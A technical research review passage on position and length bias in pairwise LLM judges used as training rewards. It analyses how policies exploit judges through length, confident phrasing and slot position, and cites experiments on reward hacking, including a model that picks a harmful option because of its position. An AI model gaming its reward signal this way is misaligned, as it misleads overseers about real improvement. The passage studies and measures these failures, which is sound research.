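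The excess was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4 points), the reverse of the pattern for position bias. Changing the criterion to reduce one bias could therefore increase the other.

In 50 of the pairs in *FormalRewardBench*, the flawed proof is long and elaborate. CompassJudger-14B chose the correct proof in both orders for only 2% of these pairs, and RISE-Judge-7B for none. The judges may have preferred the long proof in both orders, which would be a content bias that averaging keeps, or their verdicts may have changed with the order. The benchmark could be used to test this directly, but Ulusan and colleagues report accuracy by slot only for all 250 pairs together, which does not settle the question. CompassJudger-14B's verdicts flipped on 60 of the 250 pairs (24%), enough to include all the long-proof pairs it failed.

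### Auditing the judgments from a training run

All these answers were written before the test, and none came from a policy trained against the judge. A swap test cannot show much effect from a feature that benchmark models rarely use, but a policy might start using that feature after thousands of samples.

Benchmarks also tend to pair answers that are easy to tell apart. Shi and colleagues chose their baselines partly to get a range of quality gaps, and on more than half of the MT-bench pairs, at least 80% of the judges agreed. A single policy tends to produce answers closer in quality, so flips could be more common from the first training step, before the policy has learned anything about the judge.

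A trainer who judges both orders collects the data for a more relevant test as the run proceeds. For each judgment, the log needs to record the verdict or its log-odds, the training checkpoint, and the length and number of confident phrases in each slot. The trainer can then fit

ℓ = b + q + k₁L₁ − k₂L₂ + t₁C₁ − t₂C₂,

where ℓ is the log-odds that the answer in the first slot wins and q is the quality gap in its favour. L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the answers in the first and second slots, in hundreds of words, and C₁ and C₂ are their counts of confident phrases. The coefficients k₁, k₂, t₁ and t₂ give each feature its own effect in each slot. As in the previous section, half the sum, ½(k₁ + k₂), is the exploitable length bias, and half the difference, ½(k₁ − k₂), shows how strongly length changes the order effect.

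The table illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. An editor has written four versions of one answer, all with the same content. The judge compares each version with the same plain 200-word reference of equal merit, so q is zero in every comparison.

| Version (invented data) | Words | Confident phrases | Log-odds for the version when first | Log-odds for the version when second | Mean of the two probabilities |
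|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 200 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.50 |
| Long and plain | 600 | 0 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.63 |
| Short and confident | 200 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Long and confident | 600 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

Adding 400 words to the plain version raises its log-odds by 1.2 in the first slot and 0.4 in the second, so k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 0.1 per 100 words, and their average is 0.2. Adding three confident phrases raises the log-odds by 0.3 in the first slot and 1.5 in the second, so t₁ = 0.1 and t₂ = 0.5 per phrase, and their average is 0.3.

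If the edited version were always shown first, the extra words would appear four times as valuable as the confident phrases. Over both orders, the phrases are worth slightly more, at 0.9 compared with 0.8 for the extra words. Swap averaging therefore rewards the policy for adopting both features, even though neither improves the answer.

The judge's verdict flips on both plain versions but on neither confident version. If a policy learned to add the three phrases, the flip rate would fall to zero and the judge would look more reliable, even though the policy had only exploited a content bias.

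In real logs, the quality gap q is not zero, and long answers may deserve to win more often. The half-sum then mixes the judge's bias with the real merit that tends to come with length. To separate them, the trainer needs either an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings for a sample of pairs, or edited versions like those in the table. The half-difference needs neither, because subtracting a pair's log-odds in one order from its log-odds in the other cancels the quality gap. The trainer can therefore use the logs alone to check whether the effect of length depends on the slot.

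A similar comparison works when the judge only names a winner. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the policy's answer wins from the first and second slots. The first slot wins both judgments with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the second slot wins both with probability (1 − p₁)p₂. If p₁ and p₂ have log-odds q̄ + c and q̄ − c, the ratio of these two probabilities is e²ᶜ, whatever the value of q̄. Among flipped pairs, where the same slot wins both judgments, the trainer can test whether the first slot wins more often as the total length of the two answers grows. The formula holds only if the judge samples its two verdicts independently. A judge that nearly always repeats the same verdict, as GPT-4 did for Shi and colleagues, fits this assumption poorly, so the result is only a rough guide for such judges.

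To track changes during training, the trainer should repeat the fit at several checkpoints with the same prompts, reference answers and judge. In the invented example, suppose that after 500 steps the policy's answers are 200 words longer on average and contain one more confident phrase. By the half-sums, these changes alone would raise the averaged log-odds by 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the total rise were 0.8, length and tone would account for nearly all of the apparent improvement.

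The flip rate also depends on how close the answers are, so the trainer should check it at each checkpoint together with the size of the order effect and the averaged quality gap. A fall in the flip rate is as ambiguous as a rise, since it can mean either that the answers have improved or that the policy has found a feature the judge rewards in both positions.

With a flip rate near 25% and 500 independent pairs at each checkpoint, a change in the flip rate of less than about 5 percentage points could easily arise by chance. If several pairs share a prompt, the uncertainty is larger, and the trainer should estimate it by resampling whole prompts.

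Repeated judgments in the same order help measure the judge's randomness, but only if each call produces a new reply. In Anand's main experiment, which scored answers one at a time, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a cached reply. A trainer who overlooked this would conclude that the judge is perfectly consistent and attribute every flip to the slot.

The regression can find only the features the trainer has counted. The trainer may find others by reading the pairs whose order effects differ most from the regression's predictions. For example, some answers may have an opening that changes how the judge reads the second answer. The trainer can then log that feature, and add it to or remove it from a few answers to check whether it causes the effect.

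## Reports from training pipelines

Four published systems train a policy on a pairwise judge's verdicts and try to reduce position bias. They differ in how often the judge reads each answer and in what the trainer does when the verdicts from the two orders disagree. All four report better policies after training, but none trained the same policy with two ways of handling order while keeping everything else unchanged, so their results can't show how much the handling of order contributed to the improvement.

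### How each system handles order

Aggarwal and colleagues use their exhaustive and pivot schemes only for open-ended chat, where the judge scores each answer in a pair from 0 to 10. Their larger experiments in mathematics use a judge that reads one answer at a time, so the gains there are not evidence about the effect of presentation order.

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* uses a method called PPR-GDE to train small models to play characters, such as the poet Li Bai. The trainer splits the eight answers to a prompt into four random pairs. If the judge's verdict on a pair changes with the presentation order, the trainer leaves both answers out of the update instead of giving each half a point. Each answer has only one opponent, so an answer that would have lost can avoid the penalty by making the judge inconsistent, but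 it can't earn a positive reward that way.

Xu and colleagues handle presentation order differently at each stage of training. When they train their judge, Rubric-ARM, they shuffle the two answers at random. They then use the judge to label data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keep only the pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. For online reinforcement learning, where the judge compares fresh answers at every step, they average the judge's verdicts over both orders. They mention in an appendix that they randomize the order when collecting rewards, but the formula for the policy's reward includes both orders, so the remark probably refers to the judge's training. The judge uses the same rubric, a list of criteria written for the prompt, in both orders, so a change of rubric cannot cause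 its verdict to flip.

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model for creative and everyday writing, mainly in Chinese. Their judge compares each answer with a reference answer picked at random from the same group. An answer gets 1 if it scores higher than the reference "in all voting conditions" and −1 otherwise. The main text does not specify whether those conditions include both orders, or which slot the policy's answer takes. If they include both, an answer must win in both orders to get 1, and an answer that wins in only one gets −1, the same as if it had lost in both. If every vote uses the same order, more votes reduce the effect of the judge's randomness but leave its position bias in the reward.

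| System | Comparisons | Result if the two orders disagree | Judge calls for 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues, exhaustive | Every pair, both orders | Average of the scores | 56 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, pivot | Each answer with one random answer, both orders | Average of the scores | 14 |
| PPR-GDE | Four random pairs, both orders | Both answers dropped | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, online training | Each answer with an extra reference answer, both orders | ½ | 16 |
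| Jia and colleagues | Each answer with one random answer, order not stated | −1, if the votes include both orders | 7 per vote |

Xu and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt, which takes 12 judge calls. Aggarwal and colleagues' formula for the exhaustive scheme gives 28 calls for eight answers because it counts each pair once, not in both orders.

### Reducing position bias in the judge itself

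Two of the systems also try to train the slot preference out of the judge. Xu and colleagues tested several judges on six benchmarks with the answers in their original order, in reverse order and in a random mixture of the two. On PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following, the baseline judge RRM-7B was right on 29.6% of pairs in one order and 75.8% in the other. A swing this large implies that the better answers were mostly in the same slot. Its accuracy on the mixture was 51.0%, so averaging its verdicts over both orders would provide almost no information about quality on that benchmark.

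The table shows how far each judge's accuracy moved between the three orderings, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Judge | Average range of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 |

Xu and colleagues attribute much of Rubric-ARM's stability to shuffling the order of the answers during its training. Their table doesn't test this, because it compares different judges rather than the same judge trained with and without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge trained only to imitate examples, was already nearly as stable. Rubric-ARM also samples its verdicts, so some of the remaining 1.3 points may be due to chance. Even equal accuracy in both orders wouldn't rule out individual verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

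Jia and colleagues encountered position bias twice. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which wrote the example judgments for the first stage of training, scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. They started with 1,000 pairs and kept the 500 that Claude judged correctly in both orders. The judge trained on these examples tended to favor the second answer instead. After reinforcement learning on pairs shown in both orders, it chose the first answer close to half the time, but the share still varied from batch to batch.

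To reduce that variation, they weighted the judge's correct verdicts during its training. For example, if the judge prefers the first answer in 60 of the 100 verdicts in a batch, a correct verdict for the first answer gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and a correct verdict for the second gets 60/50 = 1.2. With this weighting, the share of verdicts for the first answer varied visibly less.

The weighting corrects only the judge's average preference for one slot, not the order effects on individual pairs that a policy could influence. Training the judge to pick the better answer in both orders may reduce those effects too, but the trained judge was right on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in the two Chinese writing tests.

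An average preference for one slot could still make training less efficient in this system. Jia and colleagues use the rewards of 1 and −1 directly as advantages, without subtracting the group mean, because a randomly chosen reference should make the advantages average zero. This holds only if the judge has no slot preference or the policy's answers appear equally often in each slot. If the policy's answers always came first and the judge picked the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, the average advantage would be +0.2. A constant like this doesn't favour any kind of answer in expectation, but it adds noise. The trainer also drops a prompt when its verdicts are too one-sided, which means at least 13 agree when there are 16 answers. A strong slot preference would cause it to drop more prompts.

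### The nearest comparisons

Xu and colleagues come closest to comparing two order rules, although they did not set out to do so. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with repeated rounds of DPO on pairs that survived the agreement check and another with online training on averaged verdicts, using the same judge for both. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with a baseline answer. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the tested model would win if the two answers were equally long.

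| Policy | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.5% | 36.2% | 28.2 |
| DPO rounds, flipped pairs discarded | 52.0% | 44.0% | 35.4 |
| Online training, both orders averaged | 56.2% | 44.8% | 34.8 |

After the correction for length, the two trained policies are less than a point apart, and the DPO policy is slightly better on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The training algorithm changed along with the order rule, so the differences can't be attributed to either one alone. The similar scores suggest that neither rule failed badly with this judge, whose verdicts barely depended on order by Xu and colleagues' measure.

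Another online training run used RM-R1 in place of Rubric-ARM. Training raised the average score over all benchmarks from 46.8 to 52.3 with RM-R1 and to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM. RM-R1 is more sensitive to order, but its 7B versions are also less accurate, averaging 61.7 and 59.4 on the judge benchmarks against 74.8 for Rubric-ARM. The reward formula was apparently the same in both runs, so this comparison tests the judge and not the rule for handling presentation order.

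Aggarwal and colleagues varied how many answers the judge saw at once. The policy and judge both started from Qwen3-1.7B, and training used 1,000 chat prompts. The call counts in the table assume eight answers, with the judge reading each triplet once. ArenaHard is a second chat benchmark, with separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing.

| What the judge reads | Judge calls | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
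|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 39.2% | 37.5% | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One answer at a time | 8 | 46.2% | 40.1% | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with a pivot, both orders | 14 | 42.8% | 41.0% | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 49.2% | 43.9% | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All triplets | 56 | 48.1% | 42.0% | 10.1 | 13.1 |

The pivot scheme barely improved on judging one answer at a time, and did worse on the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate. Judging all pairs beat both on every measure, though the margins of error on creative writing (about 1 to 2 points either way) overlap. Judging all pairs also gives each answer 14 scores instead of 2, so its advantage may come from the extra scores and opponents. A run that judged all 28 pairs once, in random order, would have shown what the second order adds.

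PPR-GDE combines the pairwise reward with a diversity reward for answers that differ in meaning from the rest of the group. When the paper replaces the pairwise reward with a judge that scores one answer at a time, the score for speaking in character falls from 4.99 to 4.22 out of 5. The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also allow the same comparison without the diversity reward.

| Reward | Speaking in character | Knowledge of the character | General answer quality |
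|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 |
| Single scores, diversity reward | 4.22 | 4.32 | 2.72 |
| Pairwise | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Pairwise, diversity reward | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 |

Without the diversity reward, the pairwise method leads by only 0.09 on speaking in character. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from how badly single scores combine with the diversity reward. Even the small lead reflects the combined effect of the whole pairwise method, which also drops inconsistent pairs and reduces the reward for long winning responses.

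Jia and colleagues changed even more at once. Their baseline used standard GRPO with a scalar reward model, which scores one answer at a time without written reasoning. Writing-Zero replaced the judge, its training data, the reward scale and the advantage calculation. They also tried two votes per comparison instead of one, which raised the score on their own test set from 3.84 to 3.86 and on the public WritingBench from 8.29 to 8.35. They describe voting as repeated generations by the judge, which suggests that both votes used the same order. Even if the second vote did swap the answers, which would make this a direct test of judging both orders, the gain is too small to establish a benefit.

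Judges that do better on fixed pairs do not reliably train better policies, so swap tests of a judge are weak evidence about the policy trained with it. On creative writing, Jia and colleagues' scalar reward model was more accurate than their pairwise judge (64.7% compared with 57.5%) but trained a worse policy. In Aggarwal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training a judge on other models' answers improved its accuracy on similar answers. Policies trained with those judges averaged 41.1 and 40.4 on competition problems, slightly below the 41.9 reached with the judge before that training. Making a judge more consistent under swaps could also leave the policy no better.

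Two of the systems already collect the data for a more relevant check. In Xu and colleagues' online training, a reward of ½ means that the two orders disagreed, and in PPR-GDE every dropped pair is one on which they disagreed. Neither paper reports how often the orders disagreed or whether disagreement became more common as the policy learned.

### Length and style after training

Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a judge's preference for long answers, and Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with a policy that learned to exploit it. Online training raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 22.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 8.6, so correcting for length removes more than three fifths of the gain. With RM-R1 as the judge, the gains were 19.7 and 6.5 points. Xu and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but the correction raised the policy's score before training and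 lowered it afterwards, as one would expect if short answers had become long ones.

The same sign is less consistent in Aggarwal and colleagues' results. Training on all pairs widened the gap between the uncorrected and corrected win rates from 1.7 to 5.3 points when the policy reasoned before answering, but only from 2.2 to 2.3 when it answered directly. The judge that read one answer at a time produced a gap of 6.1 points with no presentation order to favor, so a preference for length can reach the policy without position bias.

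PPR-GDE penalizes long winners by multiplying each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner in the group and dividing it by the winner's own length. If two winners have 100 and 200 words, the longer one receives half its reward. The same is true at 400 and 800 words, so the rule discourages being longer than the other winners but does not stop all answers from growing together. In the paper's examples, the policies trained on single scores reply in a sentence or two, while PPR-GDE's policy often writes several paragraphs, with stage directions in brackets. These examples are selected, and the paper gives no average lengths.

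The 3B model's score for speaking in character also rose, from 4.04 before training to 4.99 with PPR-GDE, while its general answer quality fell from 3.11 to 2.60. The paper attributes part of this fall to the diversity reward. But training on single scores alone lowered general quality further, to 2.51, so quality can fall without either the diversity reward or the handling of presentation order.

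Only Jia and colleagues measured answer length directly. They also measured how much of each answer explains or praises the answer itself, which training with a reward model can increase.

| Policy | Average length of answer | Average length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero, trained with the pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 |
| Trained by imitating example answers | 1,251 | 125 |

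Writing-Zero's answers are about as long as those of the model that learned from examples, and they contain less self-explanation. This is good evidence that a pairwise judge can train a policy without the excesses of the scalar run. The table omits Writing-Zero's starting model, so it doesn't show how much the answers grew during training. The two runs also differ in too many other ways to support any conclusion about presentation order.

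### Who judged the finished policies

Reward exploitation can look like improvement when the final judge has the same preferences as the training judge. Jia and colleagues' scalar-reward run produced largely unreadable text but scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model they tested. A separate reward model, which they had trained on human preferences for their own test prompts, gave it 2.83, compared with 3.84 for Writing-Zero.

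Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge chat answers on AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 to judge them on ArenaHard. Both are much stronger than the 1.7B judge that supplied the rewards, but as language models they may share its preference for length or a confident tone. The main text does not specify the order in which they read the answers. Xu and colleagues follow AlpacaEval's official scoring rules and also do not describe the order.

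Even if these benchmarks judged both orders, the final scores would keep any content bias that the two judges share.

The final scores for PPR-GDE contain no position bias, since the evaluators rated one answer at a time. A language model scored single replies, and a separate reward model, BaichuanCharRM, scored longer conversations. However, the training and evaluation instructions overlap. The training judge had to prefer replies whose tone and wording matched the character, and the final score for speaking in character measures much the same thing, so a policy that exaggerates a character's manner could do well on both.

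IFEval scores do not depend on a language model's judgment, because a program can check whether a response follows the instructions, such as a required format or keyword. Under the strict rule, the share of prompts on which Xu and colleagues' policy followed every instruction rose from 72.5% to 76.2% with averaged verdicts from Rubric-ARM, and to 73.6% with RM-R1. The improvement in instruction following is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the rise on AlpacaEval.

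Jia and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 166 prompts. Their second model, Writing-R1, was trained with the same pairwise method but started from a model that had already learned from examples. Raters preferred Writing-R1 to its starting model on 47 prompts, preferred the starting model on 13 and found no difference on 106, which is strong evidence that the training helped. Against a version trained with the scalar reward model, Writing-R1 won on 28 prompts, lost on 18 and tied on 120. Chance could explain a gap that small. This is the only human comparison in the four reports between a pairwise reward and another kind.

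## Controlled training experiments

Unlike the pipelines in the previous section, a controlled experiment changes one part of the reward and keeps the rest the same. Each experiment below tests one step in the argument about swap averaging, such as whether a policy learns to exploit the length bias that remains after a correction. None of them varies only the rule for handling presentation order.

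### A position the policy can choose

A policy can't exploit the position of its response as long as someone else chooses that position. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, studied a case where the policy chooses the position. They turned grade-school mathematics problems into questions with four options, A to D, and trained models from three families with GRPO. The correct option was always A in one version of the 1,266 training questions and had a random letter in the other. The reward was accurate for every question in both versions.

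The models then answered 135 new questions with shuffled options. After training on the version where A was always correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. After training on the shuffled version, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after training on either version. Some models worked out the right number but still chose A, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did this in 29% of its answers.

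Mishra and colleagues asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its text, they sampled 50 replies with the harmful option as A and 50 with it as B. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B picked the harmful option.

| Training | Harmful option in A | Harmful option in B | Mean of both placements |
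|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Correct letter shuffled | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Correct letter always A | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Always A, then 200 steps of shuffled questions | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The trained model picked the harmful career because it was in position A, and never picked it in position B. This result comes from one prompt and one model, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

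The policy in this experiment receives the lettered options and outputs a letter, so GRPO can directly raise the probability of "A". With a pairwise judge, the policy writes only the answer and the trainer decides whether it appears first or second, so training can't reinforce a choice of position.

Like these models, the judge reads two labelled answers and names one of them. If it were trained with reinforcement learning on pairs in which the better answer usually came first, it would learn to name whichever answer came first. Shuffling the order of the answers within each pair prevents this. Correcting the habit later may be harder, since 200 steps of training on shuffled questions only reduced the harmful choices in A from 84% to 70%.

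The last column of the table also illustrates how swap averaging weakens a judge's signal. Averaged over both placements, the untrained model picks the harmful career 2% of the time, and the model trained to choose A picks it 42% of the time. A judge with the same habit of choosing A would rate the two careers as nearly equal. Averaging would cancel that habit but would not restore the preference for honest work that it had overridden.

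### Leftover length dependence

A policy can control the length of its answer, but not whether the judge sees it first or second. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly a reward depended on length and measured how the policy responded. The reward came from a critic they had trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. They froze the critic and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores.

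The critic scored long answers lower, partly because they were more often wrong. But even among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, longer ones tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.43 between length and score), so some of the penalty was bias. Li and colleagues estimated this bias and corrected for it by raising the scores of long answers and lowering those of short ones.

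Four runs applied the correction at different strengths. The table gives strength as the correction's typical spread within a group of eight answers, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy is measured on the 30 problems of the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, where the policy started at 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
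|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy wrote shorter answers without a correction and longer ones with the full correction (56%), so the full correction overshot, although it was fitted to the measured bias. Across the four runs, the correlation between correction strength and change in length is 0.983, and a straight-line fit predicts no change in length at a strength of about 25%.

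Each setting had only one run, and the runs differed in length. Dividing the changes by the number of steps keeps them in the same order, at about −40%, −3%, +6% and +13% per 100 steps. By the end of the last run, 97% of answers were hitting the 5,120-token limit, so the policy might have drifted further without that limit.

Swap averaging also leaves part of a length bias, equal to ½(k₁ + k₂), the mean effect of 100 extra words over the two slots. The critic experiment suggests that the sign of this remainder determines whether answers get longer or shorter, and that its size affects how fast. The critic scored single answers, so applying the result to a pairwise judge assumes that a policy responds to an averaged verdict as it would to any other score.

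Subtracting the group's average reward did not prevent the drift. In a fifth run, Li and colleagues used the full correction with GRPO-style advantages, and answers grew 33.4% longer in only 161 steps.

Combining the correction with a threshold held answer length steady. The reward was 1 if the corrected score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, so scoring further above the threshold did not increase the reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. With the threshold but not the correction, answers still became 20% shorter within 100 steps.

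A pairwise judge that only names a winner also caps the reward for each comparison, but the threshold for reaching that cap depends on the competing answer. Against a fixed reference, extra length stops increasing the reward once an answer wins reliably in both orders. When the policy's answers compete with one another, the threshold rises as they all get longer, and the longest answer can still gain an advantage.

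The run with the highest peak accuracy also had the largest drop. Its accuracy peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on verified answers, and then fell below its starting level. The critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so the decline was hard to detect from the reward. A better warning sign was the number of times an answer restated its result, which rose from 1.8 to 67.9 and had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy on held-out problems. This is a reason for trainers who use swap averaging to read samples of the policy's answers as well as track its rewards.

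### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a trainer adds a length penalty to keep answers from getting longer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from a reward model that reads one answer at a time, minus a penalty proportional to the answer's length. They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths and ran each setting with four random seeds.

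| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they were before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change either.

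Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedging, while reward models tend to favour confident wording. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that confidence caused the errors. Shorter answers may also have contributed to the errors by leaving the model less text in which to work out the answer.

Removing a constant slot bonus should not cause this kind of substitution, because the policy could never exploit the bonus. But if the judge responds to content differently in each slot, switching from a fixed order to swap averaging does more than remove the bonus.

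In the invented example from the section on measurements, switching from always showing the scored answer first to averaging over both orders lowers the reward for 100 extra words from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises the reward for a confident phrase from 0.1 to 0.3. Training with the averaged reward could therefore make answers shorter and more confident, much as the length penalty did.

Whether a correction appears to work can also depend on how the trainer measures it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length bias from reward models. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured across all prompts pooled together. But within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO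 compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that affects training. A swap-averaged judge's length bias could likewise look small across a whole benchmark and still be large within each group of answers.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. Their proof constructs four starting policies and shows that every such score is the same for all four, although training succeeds with one and fails with another. The result holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. A swap test on fixed pairs has the same limitation, so it can't establish that a policy trained on the averaged verdict will improve.

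Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a bias correction by optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). The optimisation can be a short training run or choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they surveyed reports enough of this evidence to show that its correction removed one bias without strengthening another.

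### A judge averaged over the order of its options

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) average over the order of the judge's reply options during training, rather than the order of two competing answers. Their judge reads a single solution to a mathematics problem and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". They ask the judge twice, reversing the options the second time, and average the two probabilities of "correct".

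They then calibrated the result, adjusting the judge's probabilities to match how often solutions are correct. The adjustment multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. They fitted both constants to 1,024 labelled solutions from other models and kept them fixed during training.

Each run trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO for 100 steps, using 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem. The trainer did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. Only the reward differed between runs. A program checked the final answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, so no judge's preferences could inflate the scores.

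| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | Average answer length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 837 |
| Coin toss | 72.8% | 863 |
| Ordinary language model judge | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated decision judge | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The policy trained about as well on rewards from the decision judge as on rewards from the answer key. On the policy's answers during training, the decision judge had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a judge gives and the share of answers that are correct.

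The two judges share the same 27-billion-parameter base model, but FuturixAI, the company where Agnihotri and Kapoor work, built the decision judge. Each reward had only one training run, and the 1.3-point difference between the policies trained with the two judges could be due to chance.

Each judge averaged its verdicts over both presentation orders in every run, so the experiment can't show how much averaging helped. On fixed answers, omitting the averaging lowered the ordinary judge's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, but lowered the decision judge's by at most 0.8.

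Averaging over both orders could affect training less than it affects accuracy. If the judge favors the first option by a constant amount, a fixed option order shifts the log-odds of "correct" equally for every solution. The calibration step can remove that shift by adding a constant, and subtracting the group average also removes much of it. Averaging over both orders would then matter mainly for an order effect that differs between solutions, which this experiment did not measure.

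The table also suggests that length is an imperfect sign of exploitation. Training with the answer key made answers 25% longer, even though the key rewards only correct final answers, and training with the decision judge lengthened them by almost the same amount. Longer answers can therefore result from real improvement, so an experiment on length bias needs a comparison run whose reward has no such bias.

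### Judges that compare the policy's answers

Few controlled experiments use a pairwise judge as the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the judges' training data and later scored the finished policies. Most of the judges rated single answers, but two compared pairs.

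On fixed pairs, the two pairwise judges agreed with the larger model at fairly similar rates, 94.8% with reasoning and 90.0% without. However, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge earned high rewards from that judge but did badly with the larger model, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with both. This doesn't prove that its answers were better, because trained policies can produce text that misleads judges, including judges not used in training.

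The reward for each answer was its share of wins against the other answers in its group. Liu and colleagues do not specify in the main text which answer the judge read first, or mention swapping the order. They note that the average reward is the same for every group, which would be true if one verdict decided each pair. If the judge read each pair in both orders, and each answer was rewarded using the reading in which it came first, position bias would make the average vary between groups. The experiment compares two kinds of judge, but how the answers were ordered is unknown, so it provides no evidence for or against swap averaging.

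Whether a policy finds a weakness in its judge depends partly on how often the judge rewards answers with that flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced each kind of flawed answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in only six of those runs. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to the product.

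Those judges read single answers, but the same reasoning should also apply to a pairwise judge with a weakness in only one slot. If the policy's answer is always in that slot, the judge rewards the exploit every time it works. Under random order the judge rewards it half as often, so exploitation should take about twice as long to begin. Averaging over both orders gives half the extra reward every time, which should cause a similar delay, but neither method would remove the weakness.

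### An experiment that varies only the order rule

In the missing experiment, researchers would train copies of one policy with the same judge and change only how they handle presentation order. If they added known length effects to the judge's verdicts, the theory would predict how much longer or shorter each policy's answers should become.

An experiment can use a pairwise judge that reports probabilities to compare each of the policy's answers with a 300-word reference. The trainer's code converts the judge's probability to log-odds and adds the planted length effect. For every 100 words above 300, the log-odds in favor of the policy's answer rise by k₁ when it is presented first and by k₂ when it is presented second. They fall by the same amount for every 100 words below 300. k₁ and k₂ are the a₁ and a₂ of the earlier model, with known values. The code then converts the result back to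 a probability, which is the reward.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes the expected drift easy to calculate. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reward rises by κ for every 100 words and the lengths of the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², measured in hundreds of words squared. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential moves its centre without changing its shape, and the average length changes by

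κσ² / β.

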